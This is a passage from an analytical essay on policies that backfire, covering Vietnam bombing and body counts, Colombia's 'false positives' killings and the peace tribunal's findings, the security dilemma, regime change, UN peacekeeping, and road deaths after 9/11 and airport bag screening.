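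American strategists had expected the opposite, that villagers would drive out the guerrillas to avoid being bombed. One leaflet showed a ruined village and warned that villages supporting the Viet Cong would look the same. But unarmed villagers had little means of driving the guerrillas out. The bombing was also inaccurate. Half the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target. Dell and Querubin think anger at civilian deaths probably mattered more than economic hardship, since the economic effects seem weaker and slower, but their economic data are too noisy to settle it.

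The study's results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a low grade, without much other information. Planners would have bombed known important targets whatever the grade, so the study doesn't show whether those raids backfired. For the hamlets it does cover, the study estimates what would have happened without the policy, which the forms in Hanoi could not show, and by that comparison the bombing defeated its own goal.

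### Marines, soldiers and Chechen villages

American commanders disagreed about how to fight this kind of war. The Army relied on heavy firepower and search-and-destroy raids, and it preferred to measure enemy dead, days of large-scale operations, ammunition used and the ratio of American to enemy deaths. The Marine Corps placed small units in villages, trained local militias and built schools and hospitals, and it preferred to measure that work.

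The Marines commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions and the Army commanded the neighbouring one. Dell and Querubin compared about 300 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the border between the two. On the Marine side, the Viet Cong had an armed presence in fewer hamlets and attacked hamlets less, and schooling and health care were better. The Viet Cong's political branch was about equally active on both sides. Surveys had reached only 13 hamlets that close to the border, so Dell and Querubin compared public opinion across a wider area. There, people in the Marine region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans.

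This evidence is weaker than the evidence on bombing because the Army and Marines differed in more than strategy. Army officers spent only six months of their year in combat posts, while Marine officers could serve there all year. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of the schools, the militias and the lighter use of artillery. Dell and Querubin acknowledge these limits but find it hard to explain the results without the difference in strategy. The Viet Cong had attacked both sides of the border about equally before the Marines arrived, so the Marines do not seem to have started with an easier area. But both regions had American troops, so the comparison cannot show that the Marines' approach was better than staying out.

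Dell and Querubin report a contrasting result from Chechnya, where the political scientist Jason Lyall (2009) found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages after Russian shelling. He treated the shelling as close to random because the gunners were often drunk and had orders to fire at random intervals. Similarly, in some Vietnamese districts that the American Army took over from the Marines in 1967, 88 per cent of its artillery rounds had no specific target.

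The two studies conflict less than they first seem to. Lyall measured attacks. The Vietnam study's estimate for attacks is among its weakest, and its stronger results concern local recruitment, political organisation and tax collection. Shelling could reduce attacks from a village because people are afraid or the fighters have left, without making anyone more willing to accept the government. A count of attacks would then itself be a proxy that overstates progress towards peace. But the difference between the studies may also be real. Dell and Querubin cite other research in which civilian casualties preceded more insurgent violence in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. Indiscriminate force evidently does not backfire everywhere, so the result from South Vietnam should not be treated as a general law of war.

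### The body count

American strategists expected the war to turn at a "crossover point", when the Viet Cong would lose more people through death and defection than they could recruit. The Army's body count included only the deaths. If an operation killed ten guerrillas and drove twenty villagers to join the insurgency, the count would rise by ten and the war would be further from the crossover point.

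*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) draws on histories of the war to describe how the body count also became a quota for promotion. Senior officers set "production quotas" for their units and kept accounts of debits and credits. Men in one unit earned three days' leave at the beach for a confirmed kill, and other rewards included medals, extra beer and light duty. One soldier recalled a rule of thumb in the field that any dead Vietnamese person was Viet Cong.

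Killing a civilian to raise the body count is far worse than counting a dead civilian as a guerrilla, but it is difficult to say how often the count led soldiers to kill civilians. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined the accusation that the emphasis on body counts had encouraged troops to break the rules of engagement, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in it. That argument is based on incentives and doesn't show how many people died as a result.

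Dell and Querubin's data show how misleading the count could be. Over the course of the war, recorded Viet Cong deaths rose near the more heavily bombed hamlets. The figures include civilians and many invented deaths, so they cannot establish how many insurgents died, but they are the figures officers had. An officer would have seen enemy losses mounting near those hamlets, while more of the villages had an active guerrilla squad.

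### Colombia's false positives

Álvaro Uribe won Colombia's presidency in 2002, after several failed attempts at peace with the country's guerrilla groups, the largest of which were the FARC and the ELN. His Democratic Security Policy greatly expanded the army and, as Acemoglu and colleagues describe, gave soldiers stronger incentives to produce results. Units that killed guerrillas could expect leave, medals, training courses and promotions. One soldier said a kill brought 15 days off, and that men tried to earn their leave as important holidays approached.

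A secret directive of November 2005 added a schedule of payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups and for seizing weapons. The money was nominally for civilian informants, but the directive did not explicitly exclude soldiers, and some of them collected it. The directive limited the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for the rank and file. A superior did not have to authorise the operation beforehand, and intelligence gathered afterwards could justify a killing. The easiest way for an unscrupulous unit to collect a reward was therefore to present an unidentified body as that of a low-ranking guerrilla.

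Soldiers abducted civilians or lured them to remote places, often with offers of work, then killed them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as combat deaths. Photographs published in 2010 showed some careless staging, including a victim with his boots on the wrong feet and another with a gun's magazine inside his boot. Infobae's *Coronel (r) Juan Carlos Figueroa aceptó su responsabilidad en falsos positivos* (2026) lists farm workers, young people who had gone out to look for jobs and a 13-year-old Indigenous girl among the dead attributed to a single battalion. In 2007 the magazine *Cambio* called such killings "false positives", which became the usual name for them.

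The practice began before Uribe's presidency, but it grew enormously after 2002. In 2008 the press reported that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, on the edge of Bogotá. The government then changed the rules on rewards, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors, and the killings declined.

### Colonels and weak courts

Acemoglu and colleagues adapted Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to explain where such killings would be most common. An officer can put effort into fighting real guerrillas or into producing false positives, and the army rewards a measure that mixes the two:

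measured performance = real results + α × false positives

α ranges from 0, where courts expose every civilian death falsely reported as a guerrilla's, to 1, where the false report always succeeds. The model also includes civilians killed by accident during genuine operations, whose number rises with the amount of fighting.

A stripped-down version makes the logic easy to follow. Suppose the officer earns b for each unit of measured performance, and effort on false positives becomes steadily harder at a rate c, without affecting the effort spent on real fighting. The officer will keep going until the next bit of effort costs as much as it earns:

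effort on false positives = α × b / c

With perfect courts this is zero, however large the reward. Otherwise a larger reward increases the killing, most of all where α is high. The reward also increases genuine fighting, which depends much less on the courts. The model therefore predicts more false positives where courts are weak, but not necessarily more real guerrillas killed, and the Colombian data fit this prediction.

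The model also implies that officers who gain enough from false positives are better off with weak courts, and that the powerful ones may try to weaken the courts further.

Acemoglu and colleagues used rank to identify officers with especially strong incentives to produce results. The army grew from about 160,000 soldiers in 2002 to about 430,000 by the end of the decade, and it created brigades faster than it could produce generals to lead them. It therefore put colonels in charge of many brigades. Colonels had more to gain from good results than generals did, because promotion to general was the hardest step in their careers and depended on how their brigade performed.

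One brigade was led first by a colonel and then by a general. Colonel Borja, who led a special unit there and admitted to 57 false positives, said in his confession that the first commander, Colonel Peña Forero, wanted to top the ranking of brigades by kills and set targets for his subordinates. The general who took over investigated the brigade's figures and dismissed Borja. Reported killings fell from 181 a year to 60. The fall could reflect this general's character rather than the incentives generals face, so the wider comparison is better evidence.

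Acemoglu and colleagues compared Colombian municipalities from 2000 to 2010, using a Jesuit organisation's records of "false positives", civilians whom soldiers killed and presented as guerrillas. The organisation had compiled the records from news reports and people on the ground, including clergy, so the data were independent of the army's own claims. Between 2003 and 2008, false positives rose more in municipalities where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades and where the courts had been weaker at the outset. These municipalities had not followed a different trend before then, and the extra increase disappeared after 2008. Where colonels were more common, courts deteriorated and attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries did not discernibly decline.

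Acemoglu and colleagues state that these estimates are not causal, and that something else that changed at the same time could explain the pattern. They rule out some alternatives, including that the results are driven by mobile brigades, which always had colonels in command and worked in difficult areas. In the published article, they claim only that security did not visibly improve. Dell and Querubin make a stronger claim, that the incentives "led to a deterioration in security", but they cite an earlier version of the study.

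The finding gives good reason to doubt that the rewards improved security where officers had the most to gain from them. If the goal was to protect civilians, the murders themselves worked against it, and there was no visible improvement in security to offset them. Because the finding compares municipalities with one another, it cannot show that Colombia as a whole would have been safer without Uribe's campaign.

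### What Colombia's peace tribunal has established

Under their 2016 peace agreement, the government and the FARC set up a court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP). The court has now documented by name 7,961 victims from the years 1990 to 2016, up from a previous count of 7,837, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos*. The court reached this total by combining 150 databases with other reports.

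According to Infobae's *La JEP sentencia a cinco mandos del Ejército de Colombia* (2026), the court earlier counted at least 6,402 deaths for 2002 to 2008 alone. Its judges have so far reconstructed fewer cases in detail. Caracol Radio's *Mario Montoya y otros dos generales en retiro no aceptaron responsabilidad* (2026) gives 2,702 deaths for the same years, with more than three-quarters from 2005 onwards and 856 in 2007, the worst year.

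The timing of the killings fits the incentives. According to the court's president, quoted by El Espectador, they increased while guerrilla and paramilitary activity was falling, and in 2007 there were more than eight victims of false positives for every victim of the FARC's military actions. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that deaths of real guerrillas declined during these years, partly because the guerrillas had retreated to more remote areas. As a campaign succeeds, there are fewer enemies to kill, so if an army demands a rising body count, commanders who report honestly find it harder to meet and appear to be failing.

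Semana's *JEP imputó crímenes de guerra y lesa humanidad a tres generales* (2025) reports the court's finding that false combat kills were the main thing paramilitaries in the department of Meta provided to the armed forces. In return, the armed forces left them free to traffic drugs and commit other crimes. In June 2026, two retired generals who had commanded the brigade there publicly acknowledged orders from above to meet kill quotas, according to ABC Color's *Dos generales y 25 militares colombianos asumen responsabilidad* (2026). One admitted pressing his commanders for more kills, and the other said that the system of incentives had contributed to the crimes.

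In November 2026 the court named ten retired generals as most responsible for the spread of the killings across the country. It called on seven to acknowledge their part. The other three had already refused and face adversarial proceedings. One of them, Mario Montoya, led the army from 2006 to 2008. Semana's *JEP envió a Mario Montoya y a dos generales (r)* summarises the findings against him, which include numerical targets, rankings of units and incentives that favoured reported deaths over other results. These are investigative findings, and no court has convicted him on them.

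The prominence of generals is consistent with the argument about colonels, because senior commanders decided what to count and brigade commanders competed to produce it. The court has also pursued colonels, and JEP (2025) names Peña Forero, whose brigade Borja described, among seven charged in one regional case.

The court issued its first sentences for the killings in September 2025, against 12 retired soldiers from one battalion over 135 deaths, according to El Espectador's *Víctimas de secuestros y falsos positivos*. In October 2026 it sentenced a retired colonel who had commanded the same battalion to six years and three months in custody for 38 killings. It also ordered the state to revoke the decorations he had received for operational results, according to Caracol Radio's *JEP impone sanción de 6 años y 3 meses* (2026). In November it sentenced five former soldiers for crimes against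 35 people in and around Dabeiba, in the north-west. Caracol Radio's *La JEP impone Sanciones Propias a cinco exmilitares por ‘falsos positivos’* (2026) reports terms of five and a half to six and a half years of restricted liberty, during which they must rebuild bridges, clear mines and help search for the missing.

### A forged number and an honest one

The Colombian army judged soldiers by how many guerrillas they reported killing, and soldiers inflated the count by murdering civilians and reporting them as guerrillas. The count no longer showed how the war was going, because a rise could mean more guerrillas defeated or more civilians murdered. Stronger courts or independent checks on the bodies could have exposed the soldiers responsible.

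Vietnam's hamlet grades also went wrong, but probably not because of widespread inflation. Scores tended to fall during the years that Dell and Querubin studied. Hamlets also did not bunch just above the cut-offs, as they would have if advisers had raised scores to reach them. Advisers could not see the unrounded scores or the probability tables, so they could hardly have aimed at a cut-off. David Donovan, a veteran who had watched advisers collect the data, wrote in a memoir that they inflated the answers over time to feign progress, and some probably did.

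The grade therefore remained a useful measure of security, unlike the measures Goodhart's law describes. When it fell, the hamlet usually was less secure. But planners had misjudged how villagers would respond to bombs, and when bombing made a hamlet less secure, they treated its lower grade as a reason to bomb again. When heavy firepower failed to end the war as quickly as expected, the military establishment higher up likewise concluded that it had not used enough.

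Better data collection would not have corrected this, because somebody still had to check whether bombing made hamlets safer by comparing bombed hamlets with similar ones that had escaped. The rounding had accidentally made that comparison possible, but only with the unrounded scores, which nobody had printed or saved from the computer's memory.

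## When does force used for the sake of peace bring more war?

Villagers in South Vietnam could not bomb the United States in return, but a state that feels threatened by another can usually threaten it back, because it has its own army and can buy more weapons. Two governments that want only to be safe may therefore arm against each other until both are in more danger than before.

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the *security dilemma* in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each fears attack and gathers power to protect itself. This makes its neighbours less secure, so they prepare for the worst. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, the competition continues.

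In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asks when this competition is severe and when states can avoid it. He contrasts states with householders, who can bar their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, complained that it could open the way for a German invasion, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis agrees that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but he argues that the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies were to the British navy.

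### A game with two states

A simple game shows how two states that both prefer peace can end up in an arms race. Each state chooses whether to restrain itself or to arm. The numbers are invented, but they follow an order of preferences that Jervis takes from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters eat best if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them who leaves to chase a rabbit costs the others their meal. These are the payoffs for state A, and state B's mirror them:

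| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **A arms** | 3 | 2 |

If A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability *p*, then:

expected payoff from restraint = 4*p*

expected payoff from arming = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is A's better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so A has to be more than two-thirds sure that B will hold back. The threshold is above one-half because A loses two points by holding back when B arms, but only one by arming when B would have held back.

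Suppose A is 60 per cent sure that B will show restraint, while B is 70 per cent sure that A will. Restraint is then worth 2.4 to A and arming 2.6, so A arms and announces that its new weapons are there to keep the peace. B had been about to show restraint, which was worth 2.8 to it, compared with 2.7 for arming. But B can see A's weapons and not its motive. If B's confidence in A drops to 30 per cent, restraint is worth only 1.2 to B and arming 2.3, so B arms too. Both states then get 2, when they would each have got 4 if A had shown restraint.

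A calculated correctly but treated B's choice as fixed. If B is certain to arm in response, arming is worth only 2 to A, so restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than 2, which means *p* is above one-half. At 60 per cent, A should have held back. When *p* is between one-half and two-thirds, a government that overlooks the other side's reaction will arm and, on average, be worse off than if it hadn't. Its policy defeats its own goal in the same sense as the rat bounty. Below one-half, arming is better even allowing for the reaction.

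Voicing suspicion can lower *p*, as weapons can. Jervis notes that when a hunter says he suspects the others, they expect him to desert and become more likely to desert themselves, which gives him more reason to desert.

Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built a line, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if only it did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum favoured building but, as he points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

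### Which weapons alarm the neighbours?

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land or to hold one's own. This changes what a state risks by restraining itself. If strong fortifications raise the payoff for being the only unarmed state from 0 to 1, each state needs to be only half sure that the other will also restrain itself. If a surprise attack could destroy the country, lowering the payoff to −4, each needs to be about 86 per cent sure.

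The other variable is whether weapons and policies for defence look different from those for attack. If they do, a state can protect itself without giving its neighbour any reason for doubt. Jervis combines the variables into four kinds of world:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence looks like preparation for attack** | Doubly dangerous, and close to Europe before 1914 | A milder dilemma, and the usual state of affairs in history |
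| **Defence looks different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly safe |

Leaders' beliefs about these variables can matter more than the truth. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced European leaders that attack had the advantage. By 1914 both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation, so once war seemed likely, waiting looked dangerous. Once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. If the armies had known this beforehand, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and neither side would have gained by striking first. War might still have broken out, but leaders would have been under less pressure to act quickly.

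It can also be hard to tell which weapons are defensive. A land-based nuclear missile can be used to retaliate against a city or to destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so each side has to worry about how many the other has. Submarine-based missiles, at least those of the 1970s, were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were no use against other submarines, so either side could build more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Even a system for shooting down missiles aimed at cities may look to a rival like preparation for an attack, because a state whose cities are safe no longer has to fear retaliation.

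### Fear or ambition?

The two states discussed so far both prefer shared peace to exploiting the other's weakness. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes what Jervis called the *spiral model*, in which states that seek only security drive each other into competition and worse relations. The rival *deterrence model* starts from a state that wants to expand and attacks when it sees weakness, so arming against it prevents a war that restraint would encourage.

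This changes one number in the game. Suppose B gets 5 from being the only armed state, more than the 4 it gets from shared peace. B will then arm no matter what A does, so A gets 0 if it holds back and 2 if it arms. Arming is now A's best protection, though it ruined A's chance of shared peace when B was only frightened.

Mistaking ambition for fear can be as disastrous as the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started. Jervis thinks their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany that wanted to keep the existing order, but that it "helped destroy Europe" because Hitler wanted to overturn that order.

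Frightened and ambitious states both buy weapons, so a government can't tell from a build-up alone which kind of rival it has. It can't tell from a protest either, because a state that fears an alliance will object to it, as an ambitious one would. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that a nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, any state that objects to an alliance must be planning aggression.

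The rival's response to restraint is better evidence. Jervis expects a merely insecure state to reduce its arms if others conciliate it and to reply in kind if they confront it. An expansionist state can be expected to use a concession to gain ground. The rival's choice of weapons is also evidence where offensive and defensive weapons differ, as is its response to an offer of security guarantees. A state that wants only safety should be willing to give up chances to expand in return for guarantees, if it believes the guarantor.

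None of these tests is conclusive. A patient aggressor may accept a concession quietly and wait, and an aggressive government may later replace a peaceful one. A large concession to the wrong state can be fatal. Jervis therefore sees value in inspections and in breaking a large bargain into many small exchanges, so that each side can check what the other has done before going further and loses little if the other cheats.

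### Replacing a hostile government

A government convinced that it faces an aggressor may try to overthrow the other country's leaders, hoping that a friendly or democratic new government will bring peace. Political scientists call this *foreign-imposed regime change*, and it has happened often enough for them to study the results statistically.

Downes and Monten (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, examined whether seventy twentieth-century cases of foreign-imposed regime change led to democracy. Comparing the targets with all other countries would be misleading, because intervening states may pick countries where democracy was unlikely anyway. They therefore also matched the targets with countries that had similar domestic conditions for democracy but had not undergone regime change. Their policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, reports that on average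 the targets gained little democracy compared with similar states and were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

Japan and West Germany after 1945, the familiar successes of imposing democracy by force, were already industrialised and had little ethnic or linguistic diversity. These conditions help, as does past experience of democracy. Downes and Monten find that building institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections, achieves little where such conditions are missing. They also observe that poor and weak states are the easiest to overthrow but the least likely to become democratic afterwards. An intervener that chooses targets because they are easy to defeat is therefore likely to choose states where victory will achieve least.

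The finding about institutions is less settled than the overall average. In *Article Review 26* (2014), the political scientist Mark Peceny points out that efforts to build institutions had a strong positive relationship with democracy in the full data set of 6,618 observations, but the relationship was significant only at the weaker 10 per cent level in the matched comparison. He agrees that the matched comparison deserves more weight, but thinks a different set of cases might change the result. The study counts only interventions that forcibly removed a leader, so it leaves out foreign missions that helped to settle civil wars, some of which ended in democracy. It also leaves out failed attempts at regime change, which might shift the result in the opposite direction.

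Democracy is also only a step towards peace. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2016) examines whether an intervening state and its target get on better after the intervention, and explains why they might not. A new leader has to stay in power, and carrying out a foreign power's wishes makes enemies at home. Those opponents may force a change of policy or install someone hostile to the intervener. Rwanda, for example, replaced Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, with Laurent-Désiré Kabila in 1997, but its partnership with Kabila proved fragile. The intervener has treated a friendly leader as a proxy for a friendly country, although the country's interests have not changed.

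*Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?* (Hashimoto 2017) describes how Downes and O'Rourke estimated the effect of regime change on the chance of a militarised dispute over the next five or ten years. Such a dispute can be anything from a threat of force to a war. They used pairs of states from 1816 to 2000 that were neighbours or included a major power, and controlled for other causes of conflict. Their data contained 95 successful open regime changes, 25 successful covert ones and 32 covert failures.

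The results depended on the type of intervention. Disputes became more likely after covert operations and when the intervener installed a new leader without new institutions. They became less likely when it restored a former leader. Installing both a new leader and new institutions had no clear effect. Downes and O'Rourke conclude that regime change damages relations more often than it improves them.

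Hashimoto is more cautious. Where the study finds that regime change increased conflict, it did so by only about 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year, and many of the results were fragile. He thinks it reasonable to conclude that there was virtually no effect. He also doubts that the controls made the comparison fair, because governments overthrow their enemies, and enemies are likely to clash anyway, which would make regime change look more harmful than it is. In earlier work with Nigel Lo and Dan Reiter, Hashimoto found that imposing a new regime at the end of a war greatly prolonged peace between the former enemies, though the benefit was often temporary if the winner installed a puppet.

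The evidence that regime change fails to improve relations, except with a defeated wartime enemy, is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worsens them. The estimated damage is much larger inside the target country. Downes (2022), summarising his book *Catastrophic Success*, reports that regime change more than doubled the probability of a civil war over the next ten years, in data covering 1816 to 2008. Installing a new leader without new institutions more than tripled the probability, installing new institutions raised it less, and restoring the previous leader made no difference.

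The same objection about selection applies here, since a country with a government weak enough to topple may already be close to civil war. Researchers also disagree about which interventions are most dangerous. Peic and Reiter (2010), in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, found that regime change rarely caused a civil war unless it came with a war between states and a change of institutions. They attribute the danger to the state's weakened power to govern. Downes likewise emphasises the state's armed forces, which can collapse and scatter after an invasion, leaving armed men around the country whom the ousted leaders can recruit.

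### Iraq after 2003

Downes gives Iraq's army as an example of one that scattered in this way. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and overthrew Saddam Hussein. Their public case rested mainly on weapons of mass destruction, which Iraq turned out not to have. According to Downes and Monten, American leaders also justified the war by arguing that a democratic Iraq would start a wave of democratisation across the region.

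The invasion of Iraq set off a violent conflict between Sunni and Shia Iraqis, which made it harder for them to agree on sharing power. A branch of al-Qaeda within the insurgency grew into the group that later called itself Islamic State and captured Mosul in 2014. According to Downes and Monten, by 2013 the war had killed about 4,500 American soldiers and, by conservative estimates, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. They put the cost at more than $4.5 trillion, including interest on the debt and long-term care for veterans. On measures such as Freedom House's yearly survey, Iraq was barely more democratic than before the invasion.

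Whether the war defeated its own goal depends on which goal one means. It succeeded in removing Saddam Hussein. The attempt to make Iraq democratic was a hugely expensive disappointment, but it didn't backfire, since Iraq was barely more democratic after ten years rather than less. The case that the war defeated its own goal is much stronger if the goal was for Iraqis to live in peace, because the sectarian war followed directly from the collapse of the old order. However, Saddam Hussein's government was itself violent, and it might have faced an uprising when revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011. The statistics on civil war make it more plausible that the invasion left Iraq less peaceful during that decade, but they can't show what would have happened there without it.

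### Soldiers who keep a ceasefire

United Nations peacekeepers are soldiers too, and some scholars have accused them of prolonging wars. The military strategist Edward Luttwak argued that they cause more violence in the long run because they prevent civil wars from ending decisively. If he were right, fighting would tend to resume after a UN-supervised ceasefire had given both sides time to recover.

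The political scientist Page Fortna conducted one of the first quantitative studies of peacekeeping. She found that since the end of the Cold War, peacekeepers had reduced the chance of renewed fighting within five years of a ceasefire by 50 to 80 per cent (Craig 2007, *Pay for Peace*). Failures such as Somalia had received far more news coverage than the missions that worked.

*United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) compared monthly numbers of UN personnel with monthly civilian deaths in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008, and found fewer deaths where missions were larger. A related analysis published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum found that civil wars averaged almost 22 combat deaths a month with no UN troops and about six with 10,000.

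Nobody assigns peacekeepers to wars at random, so these comparisons have the same weakness as the studies of regime change. UN missions will look more effective than they are if the UN prefers conflicts that are already dying down, and less effective if it chooses the hardest ones. But the result has held up in many studies. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020) reviewed this research and found an "extraordinary relationship between peacekeepers and peace", despite "a number of well-known problems". Walter, Howard and Fortna point out limitations in the quantitative studies, and think researchers should now focus less on whether peacekeeping works and more on how, when and why it does.

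The two-state game suggests one reason. After a ceasefire, each side may be willing to disarm but afraid to do so alone. UN troops often stand between the two armies, where they can make a surprise attack harder and report violations. This reduces what a side risks by holding back and gives it more reason to trust the other. If their presence raises the payoff for being the only unarmed side from 0 to 1, and each side's confidence in the other from 60 to 70 per cent, the expected payoff is 3.1 for restraint and 2.7 for arming. A force that threatens neither side can therefore have the opposite effect from an arms build-up, even though both involve armed soldiers.

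Calm on the front line may still not lead to a settlement. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, a former UN Secretary-General, argued that peacekeeping creates more opportunities to make peace, but *Peacekeeping: A Barrier to Durable Peace?* calls this closer to wishful thinking than reality. Leaders who no longer suffer from the fighting may have less reason to compromise. Fortna's results are evidence against the prediction that such wars soon start again, but five years without war can't show that the parties have resolved their dispute.

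## When do safety measures cost more lives than they save?

Most safety measures have no opposing side, as arms races and ceasefires do, but the people they protect still react to them. A traveller who finds airport security tiresome may drive instead, which is more dangerous (*substitution*). A driver who feels safe in a stronger car may go faster (*risk compensation*).

Either reaction can add deaths that the regulator doesn't count. An aviation agency is responsible for deaths in the air but not on the roads. Air deaths then become its proxy for total deaths, and they can fall even as the total rises.

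### Counting both sides

The basic sum is:

net lives saved = deaths prevented in the regulated activity − deaths added elsewhere

Suppose airport screening prevents 10 air deaths a year, but the queues persuade some passengers to drive. Suppose also that roads kill 5 people per billion passenger-kilometres (one passenger-kilometre is one person travelling one kilometre), and that flying is otherwise safe enough to ignore. Then:

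break-even shift = 10 / 5 = 2 billion passenger-kilometres

That is two million people each driving 1,000 kilometres instead of flying. If half as many drive, screening saves a net five lives a year. If they go by rail instead, at 0.2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, 50 billion passenger-kilometres would have to shift from air to rail before screening did net harm. Passengers who stay at home add no deaths, so a fall in air travel doesn't by itself show that anyone is in more danger.

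Risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer, can reduce the number of lives a safety measure saves. Suppose 100 people die on a country's roads each year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot or on bicycles. Seat belts then cut an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 40 per cent. If nobody drives differently, total deaths fall to 68. If drivers crash 10 per cent more often because they feel safer, about 53 people die in cars and 22 outside them, or 75 in total. Seat belts still save 25 lives overall, although two more pedestrians or cyclists die. Crashes would have to increase by 47 per cent to bring the total back to 100.

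In this example, drivers would have to become far more reckless to cancel the benefit. A safety measure can lose its benefit more easily when it leads people to switch to another activity, because the new activity may be many times as dangerous as the old one.

### American roads after 11 September

The best-known evidence on substitution comes from the year after hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States on 11 September 2001. Americans flew less, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that some of them died because they drove instead. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, tested this with national figures for road traffic and fatal crashes. Traffic changed as follows, compared with a year earlier:

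| Period | All roads | Rural interstate highways |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

Rural interstates carry much of the country's long-distance traffic, so people who drove to avoid flying should show up there. Fatal crashes followed a similar timetable. They were very stable from 1996 to 2000 and only about nine a month above that average in early 2001. From October 2001 they exceeded the average in every month for a year, then returned to normal. After subtracting the nine extra crashes a month already present in early 2001, Gigerenzer counted 1,505 additional fatal crashes, or about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes.

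He calls this an estimate, because a study of this kind can't control for every other explanation. A rough check also suggests caution about its size. Traffic grew about two percentage points faster than before the attacks, but fatal crashes were about 4 per cent above the baseline. At average risk, the extra driving would account for only about half the extra crashes. The number of extra fatal crashes also rose from about 106 a month in late 2001 to 132 a month over the next nine months, while the surge in traffic on rural interstates was fading. The extra trips may have been unusually dangerous, or something else may have contributed.

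National totals also can't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. A reply to Gigerenzer's first, three-month study raised this problem in its title, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole group. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) later compared regions in *9/11, Act II* and found that deaths increased most where driving had increased most. Driving increased more near New York and where people had better opportunities to drive. This makes a coincidence less likely, but regional figures still can't show whether the individuals who died would otherwise have flown.

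Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, controlled for factors including time trends, weather and road conditions. They attribute 327 road deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, and as many as 2,300 in all. Gigerenzer also attributes road deaths to the attacks, but his method gives about 340 for October to December. Three months at 327 a month would be about 980, nearly three times as many.

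This pattern did not appear everywhere. After bombs killed about 200 people on commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards avoided trains for about two months. But López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found no matching rise in road deaths, and highway traffic fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. After the London bombings of July 2005, *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* reports fewer journeys on the Underground, more cycling and 214 additional cyclist casualties over six months, but no detectable increase in car accidents. What people switch to depends on what is available, so nobody can apply a figure from American roads to another country.

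Fear made people switch in all three countries. The American figures show that avoiding one danger can kill people, but they are not evidence against any safety policy.

### Did screening bags cost lives?

An earlier study by the same economists, *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007), examined a safety policy. Before the attacks, American airports screened only about 5 per cent of checked bags. Congress then required them to screen every bag by the end of 2002, and airports began doing so at different times. The study compared passenger numbers at airports that had started with those at airports that had not.

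Blalock and colleagues also looked at people changing planes at an airport, in case it had lost passengers for some unrelated reason just as screening began. These passengers had checked their bags elsewhere, so the new procedure didn't delay them, but a problem at the airport or on the route probably would have affected them too. Their numbers didn't detectably fall, while the number of people starting a journey fell by about 6 per cent, and by about 9 per cent at the fifty busiest airports. Fares and flight schedules hardly changed when screening began, so they can't explain the drop.

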